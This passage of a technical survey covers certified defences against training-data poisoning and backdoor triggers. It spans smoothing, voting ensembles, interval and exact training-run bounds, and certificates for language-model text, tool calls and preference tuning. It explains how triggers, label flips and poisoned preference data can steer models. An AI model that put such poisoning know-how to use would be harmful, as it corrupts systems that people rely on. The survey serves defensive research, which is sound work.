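Weber and colleagues' guarantee compares two models on the same triggered input, one trained on images with the attacker's pattern and the other on the same images without it. As with Levine and Feizi's vote, the label can be wrong even when both models give the same one.

The general theorem can cover a trigger in the test input if the defender adds random noise to that input too. The trigger then counts as one more altered image. In the example, the limit per image would fall only from 0.0641 to 0.0638 if the vote shares stayed the same. The main difficulty is that the models would have to keep agreeing about noisy test images.

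Weber and colleagues' proof also omits changes to labels. Its comparison dataset lacks the attacker's pattern but keeps the wrong labels that accompany the pattern in an attack like BadNets, so the certificate covers only the pixel changes. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping could still defeat their method, and they leave combining their proof with the one for flipped labels to future work.

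Their experiments used three triggers, each with a norm of 0.1: a single pixel, four pixels, and a faint noise pattern over the whole image. The table gives results for the single pixel. The last three columns count only triggered images that had fooled an ordinary network, so these certified accuracies are not comparable with those for voting. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without trigger, ordinary network | Accuracy without trigger, smoothed vote | Certified accuracy | Smoothed vote's accuracy under attack | Best data filter's accuracy under attack |
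|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% | 92.6% | 23.5% | 41.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 24.5% | 42.9% | 31.4% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 15.9% | 38.6% | 47.8% |

The method lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly, but a filter with no proven guarantee stopped this attack more often on two of the three benchmarks. The setting was also easier than it may appear, because the researchers started every network from pretrained weights and fine-tuned it on only 0.1% of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training data (about 60 or 50 images, respectively). The certificate covers changes to those few images, on the assumption that nobody tampered with the pretrained weights.

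A model trained on noisy images does badly on clean ones, so Weber and colleagues added a fixed noise pattern, different for each model, to every test image. They generated the pattern from a hash of the model's file, so it counts as part of the training procedure and the proof still holds. On ImageNette, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by the most similar training examples, they found a way to calculate the smoothed vote exactly instead of training many models. This removes the sampling error and takes about 2.5 seconds per input. The method worked fairly well on spam detection, where it certified 33% to 42% of the triggered emails that had fooled an ordinary classifier, but it certified less than 2% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

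### Small samples with random flips

Adding noise to the whole training set protects better against many tiny changes than against a few large ones. BagFlip (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) is designed for an attacker who changes a limited number of examples and a limited number of features in each. It combines bagging with random flips. The defender draws a small random sample of the training data, randomly replaces some feature values in the sample and in the test input, and trains a model on the sample. The defender repeats this many times, and the models vote on the prediction.

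As in ordinary bagging, many of the small samples contain none of the altered examples. The flips limit the effect a trigger can have in the remaining samples and in the test input.

On many tasks, BagFlip can flip only a little of the data before ordinary accuracy drops too far. It can replace each pixel with a probability of 20% on MNIST, but Zhang and colleagues had to reduce this to 5% on CIFAR-10 and the malware data, and the method then certified little. Its certified radius also has no simple formula, and preparing a lookup table for MNIST took 8 hours.

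### A separate proof for each voting model

PECAN, which uses no noise, splits the training data into parts and trains one model on each, as Levine and Feizi do. For each test input, it then tries to prove, model by model, that no trigger within a stated limit would change the predicted label. A standard tool for this, CROWN-IBP, calculates the range of values each neuron could take under any allowed change to the input. The proof succeeds if the predicted label still has the highest score under the worst combination of these values. The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, so the tool fails to certify some robust models.

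PECAN treats every model without such a proof as if the trigger controls its vote. Suppose 31 models classify a program as "malware" or "harmless". Of their votes, 22 are "malware" with a proof, 3 are "harmless" with a proof, and 6 have no proof. In the worst case, the trigger turns all 6 into votes for "harmless", so the lead is 22 − 3 − 6 = 13. Each poisoned part can flip one "malware" vote, which reduces the lead by two, so the radius is 6. After six flips, "malware" still wins 16 to 15, but a seventh would reverse the result.

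Covering the trigger reduces the radius. If 4 of the 6 unproven models had voted "malware" and 2 "harmless", Levine and Feizi's count would be 26 to 5, giving a radius of 10.

With three or more labels, the published formula can overstate the radius because it compares the winner only with the runner-up by total votes. Suppose A has 10 proven votes, B has 1 proven and 4 unproven votes, and C has 4 proven votes. B is the runner-up, and the formula gives a radius of 2. But the attacker could make two of A's models vote for C and use the trigger to move B's four unproven votes to C, and C would win 10 to 8. Checking every rival and keeping the smallest radius fixes the problem. The malware results are not affected because that task has only two labels.

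For triggers that change one feature, PECAN did better than BagFlip on CIFAR-10 and malware. On MNIST, the result depended on which networks the methods used. When both used simple fully connected networks, PECAN with 3,000 parts certified more images at every poisoning rate. When BagFlip used a convolutional network, PECAN was ahead with up to 0.63% of images altered, but BagFlip still certified some predictions between 0.98% and 1.63%, where PECAN certified none.

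### What abstaining achieves

PECAN's most striking results come from the malware attack. The table shows the results for the disguised malware under several defences. When a certified method could not certify its label, the result is counted as no answer. Isolation Forest was the best of the five empirical defences.

| Defence | Wrong label | Correct label | No answer | Correct on ordinary test files |
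|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.16% | 32.84% | – | 98.37% |
| Isolation Forest | 28.74% | 71.26% | – | 94.16% |
| Levine and Feizi's vote | 33.91% | 41.89% | 24.20% | 79.06% |
| CROWN-IBP alone | 6.64% | 28.87% | 64.49% | 62.04% |
| Feature partition | 0.72% | 34.28% | 65.00% | 76.41% |
| PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 42.44% |
| PECAN, always answering | 25.47% | 74.53% | – | 89.15% |

Zhang and colleagues report the first column as the attack success rate, but each row adds up to 100%, so the column counts every wrong label, including mistakes that the trigger did not cause. The poison and the trigger were both within PECAN's limits, so its theorem implies that PECAN would have mislabelled the remaining 2.19% of programs even if it had been trained on clean data and the programs had no trigger.

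Most of PECAN's improvement came from abstaining. When it had to answer every time, it let through 25.47% of the malware, compared with 28.74% for Isolation Forest. Isolation Forest's figure has a standard error of 8.71 percentage points, so this is not clear evidence that PECAN is better, and Isolation Forest was more accurate on ordinary files. PECAN also abstained on 56.42% of ordinary files. It would be useful only if there were a sensible way to handle the files it cannot certify, such as human review, and an attacker could try to overwhelm that review by causing more abstentions.

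The feature partition in the table comes from Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), who divide the features, rather than the training examples, among the models. A trigger that always uses the same three features can then affect at most three models, however many training examples contain it. This method worked better than PECAN on malware, but its guarantee does not cover changed labels, added or removed examples, or triggers whose position varies.

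In Zhang and colleagues' BadNets test on CIFAR-10, the trigger was an 8-by-8 patch. With feature partitioning, each model received only four pixels, and the method could not certify any prediction. For PECAN, they replaced CROWN-IBP with PatchGuard++, a test-time defence designed for patches. PECAN mislabelled 0.87% of triggered images, labelled 22.86% correctly, and abstained on about three quarters. Friendly Noise, an empirical defence, mislabelled 16.74% and labelled 83.26% correctly.

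On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues chose a setting for PatchGuard++ that made PECAN identical to Levine and Feizi's vote. PECAN's low error rate of 0.46% there came from splitting the data, so it provides no evidence for the additional proof about triggers.

### Removing the noise before training

Smoothing would reduce accuracy less if the models did not have to learn from noisy images. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) proposed adding noise to the training images and then cleaning them with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. They designed this to defend against clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker makes small changes to training images but leaves their labels correct. Against such an attacker, it does not matter that Weber and colleagues' proof does not cover label changes.

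The smoothing proof still holds with the added denoising step, because running two noisy datasets through the same denoiser cannot make them easier to tell apart. The radius formula therefore stays the same, while the vote shares may improve because the models train on cleaner images. The proof still requires a vote over many noisy copies of the training set, so training one model on one denoised copy gives no certificate. It also requires a denoiser that the attacker has not influenced.

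### Choosing the noise separately for each image

Qiao and colleagues observed that images differ in how much noise they tolerate, since an image close to the boundary between two labels may change label under slight noise. Their method, Cert-SSB, searches for the noise level that gives each image the largest radius and then trains the voting models with those levels.

The idea is reasonable, but the published guarantee appears to be wrong. For noise levels $\sigma_i$, it gives a radius of

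$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With 100 training images, a noise level of 0.5 for each, and vote shares of 90% and 10%, this gives a radius of 6.4. Weber and colleagues' radius for the same noise is 0.64, and they proved that nobody can guarantee more from the vote shares alone. The 6.4 figure is wrong because an attacker could concentrate a change of that size in one image, where it would be almost 13 times the noise level and the noise on the other 99 images would not help hide it.

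For fixed but unequal noise levels, the same Neyman–Pearson argument gives a different condition, in which each change is divided by the noise on its own image:

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2^2}{\sigma_i^2}} < \frac{1}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The attacker does best by changing the image with the least noise. In the example, if that image has a noise level of 0.25, the guaranteed radius is 0.32 no matter how much noise the other images receive.

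Even this corrected condition does not cover Cert-SSB, because Qiao and colleagues choose the noise levels using the poisoned dataset. The same search on clean data might give different levels. The clean and poisoned datasets would then produce clouds that differ in shape as well as position, but the proof compares two clouds of the same shape. To repair the proof, the defender could choose the noise levels without using any data the attacker may have touched, or prove a limit on how much poison can change them.

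Qiao and colleagues recognise that variable noise causes difficulties. They store earlier test inputs with their certified regions, and shrink or relabel a new region if it conflicts with an old one. This keeps the answers for nearby test inputs consistent, but does not address how poisoned training data affects the noise.

Their runtime estimate assumes that the search runs only on the poisoned images, which the defender cannot identify. Searching all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images one after another would take about 28 hours at their rate of about two seconds per image.

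They report better results than Weber and colleagues' method in most comparisons. At a radius of 0.75 on ImageNette, for example, certified accuracy against a one-pixel trigger was 26.66%, compared with 20.30% for Weber and colleagues' method. The reported radii are all below 2, much smaller than their formula would normally give for a whole training set, so the experiments probably used a different calculation. No valid proof supports these figures, so they are not certified accuracies in the usual sense.

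### Large triggers

All of these proofs assume a limit on the trigger, and real triggers can easily exceed it. On a greyscale image, a 4-by-4 patch that turns black pixels white has a norm of 4. Adding the patch to 100 training images gives a combined norm of 40, more than 60 times the radius in the example for Weber and colleagues' method.

PECAN is less restrictive about the training data, where the trigger can be any size because the method assumes that one poisoned example controls a whole model. It limits the trigger's size only in the test input. Zhang and colleagues used CROWN-IBP only with simple networks and triggers of one to three features, or with very small changes to every pixel. A stronger tool took 42 minutes to check one small photograph against 100 larger networks.

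Better tools could raise these limits, but some limit will remain. To certify a stop sign against every possible sticker of a given size, enough models have to recognise the sign whatever the sticker shows and wherever it is placed. If the sticker covers most of the sign, too little is left for them to recognise. Triggers that are not small changes, such as a rotation or a different colour tint, need other definitions of what the attacker may do, which Weber and colleagues left to later work.

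## Proofs that bound the training run itself

Voting and smoothing both replace one model with many, sometimes thousands. Another approach trains a single model in the usual way, or nearly so, and proves a limit on how far poisoned data could have changed it.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang took a step in this direction in 2017. They studied linear classifiers whose training data first passes through a filter that discards outliers. An attacker gains nothing from an example that the filter discards, so every useful poisoned example has to look ordinary enough to pass. Suppose the attacker adds poisoned examples equal to a share $\epsilon$ of the clean data and cannot influence the filter. Training picks the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly the model fits its examples. The average loss on the clean data therefore cannot exceed

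$$\min_\theta \left[ L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \epsilon \max_{z \in F} \ell(\theta; z) \right],$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on the clean data, $F$ is the set of examples the filter accepts, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example.

This bound covers attacks nobody has tried, but it extends to performance on new data only under two assumptions. The dataset must be large enough that the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and the clean outliers that the filter removes must not matter much to the model.

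### Intervals around every parameter

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduces Abstract Gradient Training, a method that certifies individual predictions instead of average loss and works for neural networks. For each parameter, it calculates an interval that contains the value training would produce on any dataset the attacker could have created. If every model with parameters in these intervals gives a photograph the same label, no allowed attack could have changed that label.

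Neural networks learn through a series of small updates. For each update, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which measures how the loss on that example would change with each parameter. It then shifts the parameters against the average gradient, scaled by a setting called the learning rate.

Abstract Gradient Training follows the same updates with intervals instead of single numbers. Both ends of each interval start at the parameter's initial value, which the attacker cannot influence. At each update, the method passes the intervals forwards through the network to get the range of every neuron's value, then backwards to get the range of every example's gradient. PECAN's check for triggers uses a similar calculation, but there the parameters are known and only the input is uncertain.

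The next step is to find the worst examples to poison. Suppose the attacker can replace up to $n$ of the $b$ examples in a batch with anything at all. A single bizarre example could have an enormous gradient, so the defender has to clip the gradients, cutting off any value above $\kappa$ or below $-\kappa$. To find the highest possible average gradient for a parameter, the method keeps the $b - n$ examples whose gradients could be highest and fills the other $n$ places with $\kappa$:

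$$\Delta_U = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{\text{largest } b-n} \delta_U^{(i)} + n\kappa\right).$$

Here $\delta_U^{(i)}$ is the highest gradient that example $i$ could have. The lowest possible average, $\Delta_L$, comes from the same calculation with the lowest gradients and $-\kappa$. With a learning rate of $\alpha$, the interval $[\theta_L, \theta_U]$ becomes $[\theta_L - \alpha\Delta_U,\ \theta_U - \alpha\Delta_L]$.

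Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, gradients are clipped to between −1 and 1, and one example in a batch of 10 is poisoned. The attacker can at most change one gradient from −1 to 1 or the reverse. This changes the average gradient by 0.2, which shifts the parameter by 0.02 after multiplying by the learning rate. For example, if all ten gradients for a weight are 0.4, clean training lowers the weight by 0.04. If the attacker replaces one of them, the average is between 0.26 and 0.46, so the weight falls by between 0.026 and 0.046.

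Clipping is unnecessary if the attacker can only flip labels or make small changes to existing examples. In that case, the method calculates how much each example's gradient could change and assumes the attacker picks the $n$ examples with the largest effect.

The method makes this choice separately for each parameter, which gives the attacker in the proof more power than a real one has. A real attacker must choose one set of examples, and the example that would most raise one weight is probably not the one that would most raise another. The method also allows $n$ poisoned examples in every batch. A defender who only knows a limit for the whole dataset must set $n$ to that limit, because all the poisoned examples could fall into one batch.

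After the last update, the defender passes a test input through the network with the final intervals and gets a range of scores for each label. The defender can certify the prediction if the lowest possible score for the predicted label is above the highest possible score for every other label. For example, the prediction "stop sign" for a photograph is certified if that label scores between 2.1 and 3.0 and no other label can score above 1.9.

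To cover a trigger as well, the defender replaces the test input with an interval that contains every allowed version of it, which widens the score ranges. If "stop sign" could score as low as 1.5 and another label as high as 2.2, the method can no longer certify the prediction, although there may be no single combination of poison and trigger that produces both scores.

### Why the intervals keep widening

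In the example with a batch of 10, every update adds at least 0.02 to the width of the interval. After 100 updates, the interval is at least 2 wide, which is often more than the size of the weights.

Real training behaves better than this because when poison pushes a weight too high, later gradients tend to pull it partway back. Interval arithmetic misses this correction because it treats the weight and its gradient as independent. Suppose a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, its gradient equals its own value, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each update then multiplies the weight by 0.9, so the true range after one update is 0.81 to 0.99. The interval calculation instead pairs the smallest weight with the largest gradient and the largest weight with the smallest gradient, which gives a range of 0.79 to 1.01, wider than before.

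*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) shows that this always happens, because subtracting one interval from another adds their widths. It also analyses a simplified case with a single best value for the parameters. The intervals move towards that value until they contain it, and then the calculation can start to diverge.

The obvious remedy is to make fewer updates. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data than normal. In their MNIST experiment, they trained for three passes with all 60,000 training images in each batch, so the run had three updates.

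FullCert also uses intervals but assumes a different attacker, who can change every feature of every training example and of the test input by a tiny amount but can't change the labels. Lorenz and colleagues tested it on Two-Moons, an artificial task with two crescent-shaped groups of points. Certified accuracy averaged 83.9% when each coordinate could change by up to 0.0001, 71.5% at 0.01 and 36.7% at 0.1.

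They also trained a small network to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. With changes of up to 0.0001 per pixel, certified accuracy was about 60% when they trained from scratch, compared with about 50% for guessing. Starting from a network already trained on 100 trusted images improved the result. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, so this guarantee covers almost nothing an attacker could do to such a file.

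### Exact calculations within an update

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) computes tighter bounds by solving optimisation problems at each update. It writes the allowed data changes, the forward and backward passes and the parameter update as equations and inequalities. A solver then finds the lowest and highest value each parameter could have after the update, so a network with 1,000 parameters requires solving 2,000 problems per update.

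They give a small example of what this gains. A network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 2, and its output is

$$-(x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2).$$

The first term lies between −4 and 0 and the second between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts the output between −4 and 2. But the output can reach 2 only if the inputs add up to 0 and differ by 2, which is impossible. The solver keeps track of both inputs and finds the true maximum, 0.

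The equations can also describe attackers that are awkward to express as intervals, such as one who may only raise certain values or only alter examples from one class. Lorenz and colleagues report more stable training than with earlier methods, and higher certified accuracy when the allowed changes were large.

MIBP-Cert is exact only within each update. Between updates it keeps only an interval for each parameter, which loses information about which combinations of values can occur together. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this loss in *Abstract Gradient Training*. They trained a ten-parameter classifier on 128 points in 14 updates and let the attacker flip one label. The table gives the total width of the ten final intervals.

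| Calculation | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact within each update | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact over five updates at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact over all 14 updates | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

With one flipped label there are only 128 possible attacks, so Sosnin and colleagues could retrain the model for each one. For each end of every interval in the last row, they found an attack that reached it. Interval arithmetic therefore made the total range about 22 times as wide as it needed to be. Exact calculation within each update, which is essentially MIBP-Cert's approach, removed less than half of the excess.

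Solving the whole run at once took less time than solving it five updates at a time, probably because there were fewer problems to solve and none started from intervals that were already too wide.

### One problem for the data, the training and the test

Even exact intervals lose some information, because there may be no attack that produces a model with every parameter at its worst value. In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues removed this last source of looseness with the exact method mentioned at the start of the report. It combines the data changes, every training update and the final test into one mixed-integer problem, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

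Each training example gets a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 otherwise, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the budget. Equations describe how the data determines each gradient, how the gradients determine the next parameters, and which label the final model gives each test input. The solver searches for the data changes that cause the most test errors.

While it runs, the solver tracks the damage done by the worst attack found so far and a proven upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, the defender has both the worst possible attack and an exact certificate. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate, but it may overstate the possible damage.

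All the models tested had a single linear layer. The datasets had between 80 and 320 training examples, and each problem had a time limit of one hour. Halfmoons, another task with two crescents, had 100 training points and nine input features. The solver could prove that it had found the worst attack only for budgets of up to five flipped labels. To speed up the search, Sosnin and colleagues added a program that retrains many models in parallel with different labels flipped. For budgets of up to about four flips, this program can sometimes find the worst attack by trying every combination. There are about 3.9 million ways to flip four of 100 labels, but 1.2 billion ways to flip six.

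Sosnin and colleagues found that earlier bounding methods certified 0% accuracy in every setting they tried. They attribute this to the small datasets, where each poisoned example has more influence than in the earlier experiments. But the exact method certified useful accuracy on the same task, so a bound of zero can be very weak evidence about the model.

The worst attacks can also be informative. On a diabetes progression dataset, an attacker trying to keep the training loss high could change 50 of the 320 training targets by up to 0.5 each. The worst attack made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

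### Exact certificates for infinitely wide networks

Another way to get exact results is to study networks whose layers are infinitely wide. Training such a network is equivalent to a simpler method, in which each training example influences a prediction according to its similarity to the test input. The neural tangent kernel defines this similarity as how closely the network's gradients at the two inputs line up, averaged over random initial parameters.

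The similarities depend on the inputs, not their labels, so flipping a label leaves them unchanged. The proof then only has to analyze a support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest margin, instead of tracking the network through every update.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used the kernel to certify graph networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite each other. Its certificates cover attacks that alter these items' features, including backdoor attacks. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gave exact certificates for flipped labels, both for single predictions and for a whole test set. Its method requires solving a hard integer problem and is practical only for a few hundred labelled examples.

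In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) found conditions under which the calculation takes polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the amount of data. This made exact label-flip certificates possible on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

They also used these certificates to improve Levine and Feizi's vote, whose proof assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. Suppose three models all vote for A, and the attacker wants B to win. Levine and Feizi's formula gives a radius of 1, because two flips might change two models' votes. If an exact calculation shows that the three models need 4, 7 and 12 flips to switch to B, the smallest successful attack takes 4 + 7 = 11 flips, so the radius is 10.

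On CIFAR-10, ten models with this extra information withstood up to 26.5% more label flips, in the median over test images, than 1,000 models without it. Splitting the data into ten parts instead of 1,000 also gives each model far more training data. The improvement in robustness supports the suspicion that the assumption about captured models is a major reason voting certificates are loose, at least for flipped labels.

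The results are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A network of ordinary width may train differently, and the proof does not bound the difference. A defender could avoid this by making predictions with the kernel method, but would then give up the ordinary network that the certificate was meant to protect.

### What has to stay fixed

Certificates from the interval and mixed-integer methods apply to one training run. They assume that the clean and poisoned runs start from the same parameters, use the same settings and process the examples in the same order. Retraining with another random seed therefore requires a new certificate.

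The fixed order is a strong assumption because a replacement example has to take the exact place of the original. If an attacker instead inserts one image near the start of the dataset and every later image shifts by one place, many batches change and the certificate does not cover the result. Levine and Feizi's hash function avoids a similar problem for voting. Abstract Gradient Training can drop the assumption by searching the whole dataset for the worst examples instead of each batch, but this makes the bounds looser.

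The defender could also assume that the attacker does not know the order and that the poison is spread uniformly at random. Most batches would then contain only a small share of it, so a smaller $n$ per batch would be enough. The guarantee would hold only with high probability, and it would fail against an attacker who could influence the order.

Rounding errors are another gap between the theorem and the program. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that FullCert's software does not control them, but expect the effect to be negligible.

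### The largest models and budgets

Interval bounds need the least computation of these methods and have been applied to the largest ordinary networks. Sosnin and colleagues say that Abstract Gradient Training typically takes less than twice as long as normal training. In three of their four experiments, each update took between 1.3 and 2.1 times as long, but on retinal scans it took almost ten times as long (0.96 seconds instead of 0.10).

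An experiment on MNIST compared certificates against flipped labels after each image had been reduced to 32 numbers without using the labels. Abstract Gradient Training beat Rosenfeld and colleagues' label smoothing only for small numbers of flips, and it never beat Levine and Feizi's vote among 3,000 models. But the vote took about 20 hours to train, while Abstract Gradient Training's interval bounds took seconds. Mohgaonkar and colleagues likewise found that interval bounds can become uninformative after a few updates, especially with more than two labels.

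The method works better when the model predicts a number or chooses between two labels. In one experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons predicted household electricity use from about two million records. The bound on the error remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 records in every batch. Making the network wider or deeper loosened the bound. Under simple attacks, the parameters stayed close to the path they would follow with clean data, well inside the intervals, though stronger attacks might have moved them further.

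The experiment on retinal scans tested a common situation, in which a developer adapts a trusted network to new data from a less trusted source. The network, which had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, had already learned to separate normal scans from two kinds of abnormal ones. Sosnin and colleagues then trained only its final layers on batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed a third abnormality and might be poisoned. With fewer than about 600 flipped labels per batch, or a fifth of the untrusted labels, the certified accuracy was higher than the original network's, so the new data was provably worth using. If the attacker could instead change pixels by up to 0.02, the limit was about 500 images per batch.

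The guarantee against triggers was much weaker. Even with no poisoned training data, certified accuracy fell below 50% when every pixel of the test image could change by 0.009. Sosnin and colleagues note that a more precise check of the finished network could improve this result.

The largest network tested was PilotNet, which predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image and has four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It was adapted to a video with difficult lighting by training only the fully connected layers, so the proof treats the convolutional layers as fixed. The attacker could shift up to 300 steering labels in each batch of 10,000 by as much as 0.01. The method still bounded the predicted steering angles, but the bounds loosened quickly as the allowed shift grew.

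## Certificates for text generated by language models

The certificates described so far protect a single label or number. A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and chooses each one based on the prompt and the tokens before it.

A certificate for one token is not enough, because it assumes that the words before that token stay the same. Suppose a vote among separately trained models produces the instruction "Add 2.3 g of copper sulfate", and the quantity has a large certified radius. If an attacker can change "Add" to "Pipette", the models vote on the quantity with different preceding text, and the radius no longer applies.

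A language model can also give many different answers that are equally harmless. When a classifier's label changes, the new label is usually wrong. But it doesn't matter whether advice on cleaning a kitchen counter starts with "To" or "You", as long as it doesn't recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. A certificate against every change treats a different first word the same as that dangerous recommendation.

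*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addressed both problems and gave the first certificates for generated text against poisoned training data.

### Stability and validity

They define two properties. An answer is stable if no attack within the budget can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no attack within the budget can produce a particular harmful output. Write $F_D(x)$ for the answer to prompt $x$ after training on dataset $D$, and $h$ for the harmful output. For a budget of $k$, the two properties are:

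$$\text{stability: } F_{D'}(x) = F_D(x), \qquad \text{validity: } F_{D'}(x) \neq h, \qquad \text{for every } D' \text{ with } |D \ominus D'| \le k.$$

Validity is usually easier to prove, but it covers only outputs that the defender has specified. If the same dangerous advice is reworded, it counts as a new output and needs its own certificate.

Validity is also less useful when the data may already contain poison. A stability certificate then shows that clean data would have led to the same answer, while a validity certificate shows only that clean data would not have produced $h$. The defender can already see that the actual answer is not $h$, and a simple filter could check this automatically. Validity therefore matters mainly for data that the defender trusts now but an attacker may alter before the next training run.

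### Ruling out a harmful token

Ghitu and Wicker prove validity with Targeted Partition Aggregation, which uses Levine and Feizi's vote to choose each token. The proof again assumes that changing one example gives the attacker control of one model's vote.

To prove stability, the defender compares the vote counts of the top two tokens. Proving validity requires finding the fewest votes an attacker must change to make a particular harmful token win, even if that token starts with few votes. The attacker's best strategy is to move votes from the leading token to the harmful one. Once the leading token has dropped to the level of the second, the attacker takes votes from both, then from the top three, and so on until the harmful token catches up.

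Suppose 20 models cast 12 votes for token A, 6 for B and 2 for a harmful token, and ties count as wins for the attacker. Moving three votes from A to B creates a 9–9 tie, so the output is stable against only two changed votes. To make the harmful token win, the attacker has to move five votes from A to the harmful token, which creates a 7–7 tie. After four, A still leads by 8 to 6, so the certificate rules out the harmful token for up to four changed votes.

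The difference grows when several harmless tokens share the vote. If three harmless opening tokens get 8, 7 and 5 votes and the harmful one gets none, a single change can alter the output, so the stability radius is zero. But the harmful token needs five votes to tie for the lead, three taken from the first token and two from the second, so the certificate again rules it out for up to four changes.

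The formula printed in the paper's algorithm does not match this reasoning. It appears to count the votes the harmful output would end up with, instead of the votes it would have to gain. If 300 of 500 models vote for one output and 200 for another, changing 50 votes is enough for a tie, but the formula gives the second output a radius of at least 200. The two counts agree when the harmful output starts with no votes. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of the validity radii reported below are too large.

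### Longer passages and conversations

To certify a longer answer, the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, vote on the second token, and so on. If the first token is stable against five changes, no attack of that size can alter the text on which the models base their second vote. The radius of a passage is therefore the smallest radius among its tokens. If four tokens have radii of 7, 5, 6 and 2, the first three are stable against five changes, but all four are stable against only two. The proof already allows for an attacker who uses the full budget on every token, since a corrupted model can cast a bad vote each time.

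To rule out a harmful phrase, the defender gives the models the start of the phrase, checks whether the next harmful token could win the vote, and repeats this for each token. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest radius from these votes. This is more cautious than necessary, because the attacker has to win every vote. If "ammonia" needs nine changes to win after "mix bleach with", the whole phrase needs at least nine, even if the earlier words need fewer.

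Voting on every token is slow because all the models have to finish one vote before any can start the next. In a faster version, each model writes a phrase of several tokens on its own, and the models then vote on whole phrases. Five-token phrases cut the work of computing validity certificates to about a fifth, with similar guarantees. But two models that give the same advice in slightly different words vote for different phrases, so long phrases can leave the winner with only a small lead. Later phrases in an answer were sometimes more robust than earlier ones, because many of the models were by then giving the same stock refusal.

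A conversation can be harder to attack than a single answer. If the user asks "Are you sure?", a false answer may do little harm unless the attacker can also control the model's reply. The attacker must change both answers with the same poisoned dataset, so Ghitu and Wicker adapted Chen and colleagues' collective certificate, which calculates how many predictions one attack could change. They tested their version on batches of 100 prompts from a dataset rather than on successive turns of a conversation.

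### A test on tool calls

Some language models act as agents that call outside tools, for example to send an email or transfer money. Ghitu and Wicker tested whether poisoned data could make an agent call the wrong tool. They split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 examples. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each part. This language model has about a billion parameters and 16 layers. They also tried tuning only the last three layers, which takes less compute.

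| Version | Correct tool | Median certified radius | Seconds per response on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no tuning | 40% | – | 0.3 |
| 500 models, last three layers tuned | 54% | 163 | about 25 |
| 500 models, all layers tuned | 67% | 249 | 150 |

A radius of 249 is 0.5% of the training data and close to the maximum that 500 models can certify, so nearly all the models must have agreed in at least half of the test cases. For this test, Ghitu and Wicker counted all other valid tool calls as harmful. The certificate therefore had to rule out the closest rival call, which makes it almost the same as a stability certificate.

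The radius does not depend on whether the agent chose the right tool, and a third of its calls were wrong. Ghitu and Wicker compare the vote with the original model but not with a single model tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unclear.

Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one GPU, but running them one after another takes two and a half minutes for each tool call, which is longer than a user would wait. Running them in parallel could cut this to about 0.3 seconds but would require far more hardware.

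### Results for preference tuning

Developers often train a chatbot on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, a step called preference tuning. An attacker who can influence these pairs could teach the model to prefer harmful answers. Ghitu and Wicker split a public preference dataset from Anthropic into 20 parts and tuned one model on each. They did this with three small language models, and the table gives the results for OLMo-1B. The run-off in the table is Rezaei and colleagues' second round of voting between the two leading options.

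| Certified result | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 | Budget 7 | Budget 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change, plain vote | 94.64% | 83.19% | 70.21% | 58.52% | 45.54% |
| First token cannot change, run-off | 100% | 99.63% | 96.33% | 85.45% | 62.01% |
| First token cannot become the harmful one | 100% | 100% | 99.10% | 82.57% | 54.78% |
| Average unchanged tokens, plain vote | 6.14 | 2.82 | 1.44 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
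| Average unchanged tokens, run-off | 8.09 | 6.55 | 3.65 | 1.89 | 0.80 |
| Average tokens before the harmful answer could take over | 20.78 | 19.67 | 19.34 | 14.69 | 9.21 |

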